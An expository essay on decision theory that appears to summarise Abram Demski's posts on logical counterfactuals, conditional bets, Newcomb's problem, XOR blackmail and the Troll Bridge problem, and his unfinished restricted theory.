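A two-boxer will say that the causal hypothesis survives because it is true. After the agent has taken one box, anyone can see that the big box had $10 in it and the small one $1, for a total of $11. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether the same money would have been there if she had taken both boxes, and no record of past payoffs bears on that. Eisenstat offered a different defence. An agent might believe that the predictor puts in the $10 only when she takes one box as an experiment, and that one-boxing for its own sake would pay nothing.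 She never one-boxes for its own sake, so she never finds out whether she is right. Demski agrees that she couldn't learn in that situation, but he doubts that this justifies a learning rule that protects the causal hypothesis everywhere.

One remedy is conditional bets, which the bookmaker refunds if the agent doesn't do the act in question. The trader would then keep his $5 from every undecided round, and the logical hypothesis would soon set the prices. But this remedy assumes that only the payoffs of acts the agent did are evidence about what those acts would bring, and a two-boxer can fairly say that this assumption is the point in dispute.

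An agent also can't use conditional bets to learn about acts she never performs. Demski's 2018 post gives XOR blackmail as an example. Someone who always refuses to pay finds termites whenever she gets a letter, someone who always pays finds none, and neither gets evidence that would change her mind.

### Troll Bridge

Demski keeps counterfactuals even if betting and learning both push U(A) towards V(A), which would be an obvious reason to choose by V(A) instead, as in EDT. The reason is a problem that the forum post *Troll Bridge* credits mainly to Eisenstat. The problem grew out of *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where an act's payoff depended on whether arithmetic is consistent.

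An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or stay where it is, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. The agent is certain of everything it can prove. It does the act with the higher conditional expected utility, unless it assigns probability zero to crossing, in which case it crosses. This exception is a version of Nesov's rule from the section on proof search, and crossing because of it counts as crossing for a dumb reason.

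Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of S, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. So it crossed because it gave crossing probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this from its own code and the troll's.
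5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, so it stays. The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. The agent would stay even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit and it was almost certain that its reasoning was sound. An agent that learns from experience can cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again.

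Some readers thought the agent was sensible to stay put. In a simpler version, the agent acts only on proofs, and crossing would mean that it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was that staying put is defensible for an agent that can't weigh risks, but expecting the explosion is still a mistake. A chess player has to work out where a move leads before judging whether only a fool would play it. If she starts by assuming that playing it would show she had gone mad, she may reject a good move.

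An agent that chooses by conditioning goes wrong here because it treats crossing as evidence that it has malfunctioned. *Troll Bridge* compares this with EDT's advice not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. But the lesion problem needs a stipulated correlation between smoking and cancer, whereas here the agent creates the evidence against crossing by being ready to act on it.

An agent that chooses by counterfactuals can avoid this problem. Suppose its counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10, and would still be 10 if S were provable. Step 2 then fails, because the agent might have crossed for the good reason that crossing looked best. The proof of S needs that step, so nothing lowers the conditional expectation, which can also be 10. The two expectations would differ only if S were provable. Since it isn't, they agree, and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

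A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't choose by EDT, while followers of EDT don't cross. Nobody could get across safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

### The restricted theory

This led Demski to a restricted theory, which keeps counterfactuals separate from conditional expectations but adds constraints to make the two agree in practice. Given good feedback, the constraints must make an agent's learned counterfactuals approach its learned conditional expectations. In the repeated Newcomb problem, for example, the agent should come to accept the logical hypothesis. But the constraints mustn't make the two equal by definition, or a proof that crossing is bad would also lower the counterfactual expectation for crossing, and the agent would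 again refuse to cross the bridge.

Demski acknowledges in his 2021 post that he hasn't constructed such a theory. He considers adding axioms to the permissive theory and introducing a new kind of conditional bet. The usual bet on A given B combines a bet that both are true with a hedge that returns the stake if B is false. If someone proves that B rules out A, that bet becomes worthless, which is the problem at the bridge. Demski wants a basic conditional bet that keeps its value despite the proof, as long as crossing never actually turns out badly. He admits that this is radical. Philosophers who reject the ratio definition of conditional probability usually still accept the ratio wherever it is defined, but he would sometimes reject it even there.

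Demski opens the post by calling the problem of counterfactuals mostly settled, apart from some mathematics. In the comments he conceded that he should have put this more modestly, but he was still fairly confident that some version would work. Another commenter outlined a theory under which an agent was supposed to avoid the Dutch book, cross the bridge and cooperate with a copy of itself. The commenter hadn't fully formalised the theory, offered no account of learning, and added that whether the agent took one box depended on how one set up the problem.

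If completed, the restricted theory would answer much of the tuning objection. A theorist couldn't choose freely between the causal and logical readings of Newcomb's problem, because experience would favour the logical one. She could also defend the constraint by pointing to exploitable bets and forecasts that stay wrong, not just to that verdict. But a two-boxer can still reject how the theory counts evidence, and nobody can check whether one theory can meet all of Demski's requirements at once until someone states the axioms.

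### Why the constraint doesn't produce updateless choice

Demski treats counterfactual mugging, the transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail as examples of a separate problem that his theory of counterfactuals isn't meant to solve. The betting constraint removes one way of reaching the updateless answer. In the second section, supposing that a visibly full box B might have been empty lowered U(both) to 506,000. But V(both) is still 1,001,000, and a bookmaker can exploit the difference. If U(both) has to match V(both), taking both boxes is once again better by $1,000. The constraint changes nothing in counterfactual mugging, because U and V already agree there.

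An agent who accepts the constraint can therefore reach the updateless answers only by acting on her earlier beliefs or by doubting what she sees. Demski named these two options in 2018. The following year, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he noted a further difficulty for his own argument, which is that the Dutch book exposes a conflict between an agent's earlier and later judgments, but EDT produces such conflicts too. Anyone who finds all such conflicts unacceptable has a better reason to become updateless than to make U(A) equal V(A).

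In the same post, Demski looks for a way to learn updateless behaviour from experience. An agent who takes both boxes whenever she sees a full one will never see a full one in real life, so it seems she can't learn what doing so leads to. But she can work out from her own program that she would take both if she saw a full one, and she can observe that the box in front of her is empty. Demski couldn't turn this into a working method, and he later added a note that he no longer endorsed the direction the post recommends. By 2021 he was again treating counterfactuals and updateless choice as separate problems.
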